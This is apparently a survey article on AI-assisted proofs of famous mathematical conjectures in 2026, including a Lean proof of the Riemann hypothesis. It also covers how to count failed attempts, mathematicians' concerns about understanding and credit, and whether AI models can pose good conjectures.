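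Stepanov had proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, so Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain's length be the square root of the length of the sum over primes they were studying. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He works for Anthropic, and his account of who contributed what is harder to check than the proof.

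The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) expressed full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the library, and two tools had confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

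Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, wrote a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. It became public on the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Nobody can yet explain Alpöge's proof from beginning to end. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), Alpöge himself has not mastered large parts of it, and a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that version at two minutes a page, 40 hours a week, would take four years. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Clay Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as active because its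 rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Other results of November and December

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated in 2009. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed a check in Lean, and experts have since worked through it and understood it.

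Three more results followed in the first days of December. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The model built an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

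An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof checker Lean verified the main result. At Google DeepMind, a team of Gemini agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which makes statistical predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and computers checked the main theorems.

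Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long, so a machine proof can be short enough to read even when it resolves a famous question.

### What is known about failed attempts

If a system makes 10,000 attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts one, the proof is as sound as if it had been the only attempt. The failed attempts matter mainly for judging how capable the system is and how much its results cost. Empirical research is different, because a false hypothesis will pass a statistical test by luck if it is tested enough times.

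In August, OpenAI published proofs for ten problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress, and said each proof cost less than $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model solved one problem in twenty, each solution cost about $40,000. The 372 results of October are hard to judge for the same reason. A model that solved 372 problems out of 400 would be far more capable than one that solved 372 out of 40,000.

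In the September run, OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were then open and solved one, which gives a rough success rate. But its staff took agents off the other five after the Euler result, so those failures don't show what a longer run would have achieved.

A fixed list of problems avoids these difficulties. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran a model in February on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, so anyone could count the failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's fixed list of Erdős problems, which suggests that the many successes give too favourable an impression of what a model can do with a typical hard problem and a small budget.

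Reported failures can also go out of date quickly. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a new result about the zeta function. Three months later, Alpöge and a newer Claude had a proof.

### Understanding as the goal

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal.

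A famous problem is useful partly because people invent new ideas while trying to solve it. If a machine solves it with a proof nobody can follow, mathematicians learn that the statement is true but may lose a reason to look for those ideas. This concern is realistic, since Aaronson expects it to take years to distill the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The matrix result can be used to answer the medallists, because within weeks a machine's proof had led people to a clearer proof and a general method. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* similarly says that an AI disproof from May has already inspired further work. That disproof was of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Some mathematicians also just want to know the answer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton,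 who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled".

These examples show that a machine proof can lead to understanding, but not that it usually will. Pass and the others had to choose to study OpenAI's argument, and there may be too few mathematicians to do the same for hundreds of results at a time. The reply also does not address Tao's worry about secrecy, because a readable proof would not stop a company from racing to finish someone else's project.

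### Who gets the credit

AI companies disagree about who should be listed as a proof's author. OpenAI publishes its mathematics under the company's name, while Anthropic named Claude as author of the August paper on the zeta function. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

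The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis. The title of Mowshowitz's article puts Claude first, and Alpöge shared the credit in a statement.

Readers normally assume that a paper's named authors had the ideas and will answer for mistakes. With AI, the source of the ideas and the person responsible can be different. Claude may have supplied most of the ideas in the August paper, but it can't answer for the paper in the way that Furman and Alpöge can. Readers learn more from a statement of roles like Anthropic's than from any choice of author. Including the prompts would make the statement more useful, because readers could see how much of the idea was already in the question. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the Navier–Stokes prompts during their dispute.

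### Posing a good conjecture

People posed all the famous questions that AI settled in 2026. Posing a good question is a separate skill from answering it, and a proof checker can't measure that skill. A program could easily produce many claims like "the digits of 7ⁿ always add up to more than *n*". This one is almost certainly true and seems very hard to prove, but little would follow from a proof. Thousands of published results, by contrast, assume the Riemann hypothesis.

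Models do make useful conjectures while working on a proof. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain is one example, as is every helper statement that an agent writes down before proving it. The agent learns fairly soon whether such a guess helps, because the larger proof either succeeds or fails. There is no such test for a new research question, and its value may take decades to become clear.

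The August paper is slightly stronger evidence. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to produce one but recognised that it had found something else of interest. It volunteered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. That took some judgment about what is worth reporting, though the result still came from a question a person had asked.

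Agents have more freedom in Station, a simulated research community. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes how about six agents, based on different models, choose their own research directions, run experiments, and publish papers that the others can read and build on. In August 2026, Station's agents obtained new results on five problems. People had set the goal in advance, so the agents chose only how to pursue it.

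The October study moves closer to posing questions by giving the agents tasks that have no objective score. It acknowledges that judging the results then often requires the opinion of researchers in the field. In one of its examples, a list of every weight in a circuit inside a language model would describe the circuit accurately, but researchers would value an explanation of how it works far more. They might likewise value a short proof of a theorem far more than 17 million lines of Lean that prove the same theorem.

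Researchers could test how well a model makes conjectures by training it only on mathematics published before some date, asking it for the most promising open questions, and counting how many of those questions mathematicians later took up. Experts could also rank a mix of a model's conjectures and new ones from people, without knowing the source of each. The first test would favour questions that people were likely to think of anyway, and the second would depend on the experts' taste, so both would be worth doing.
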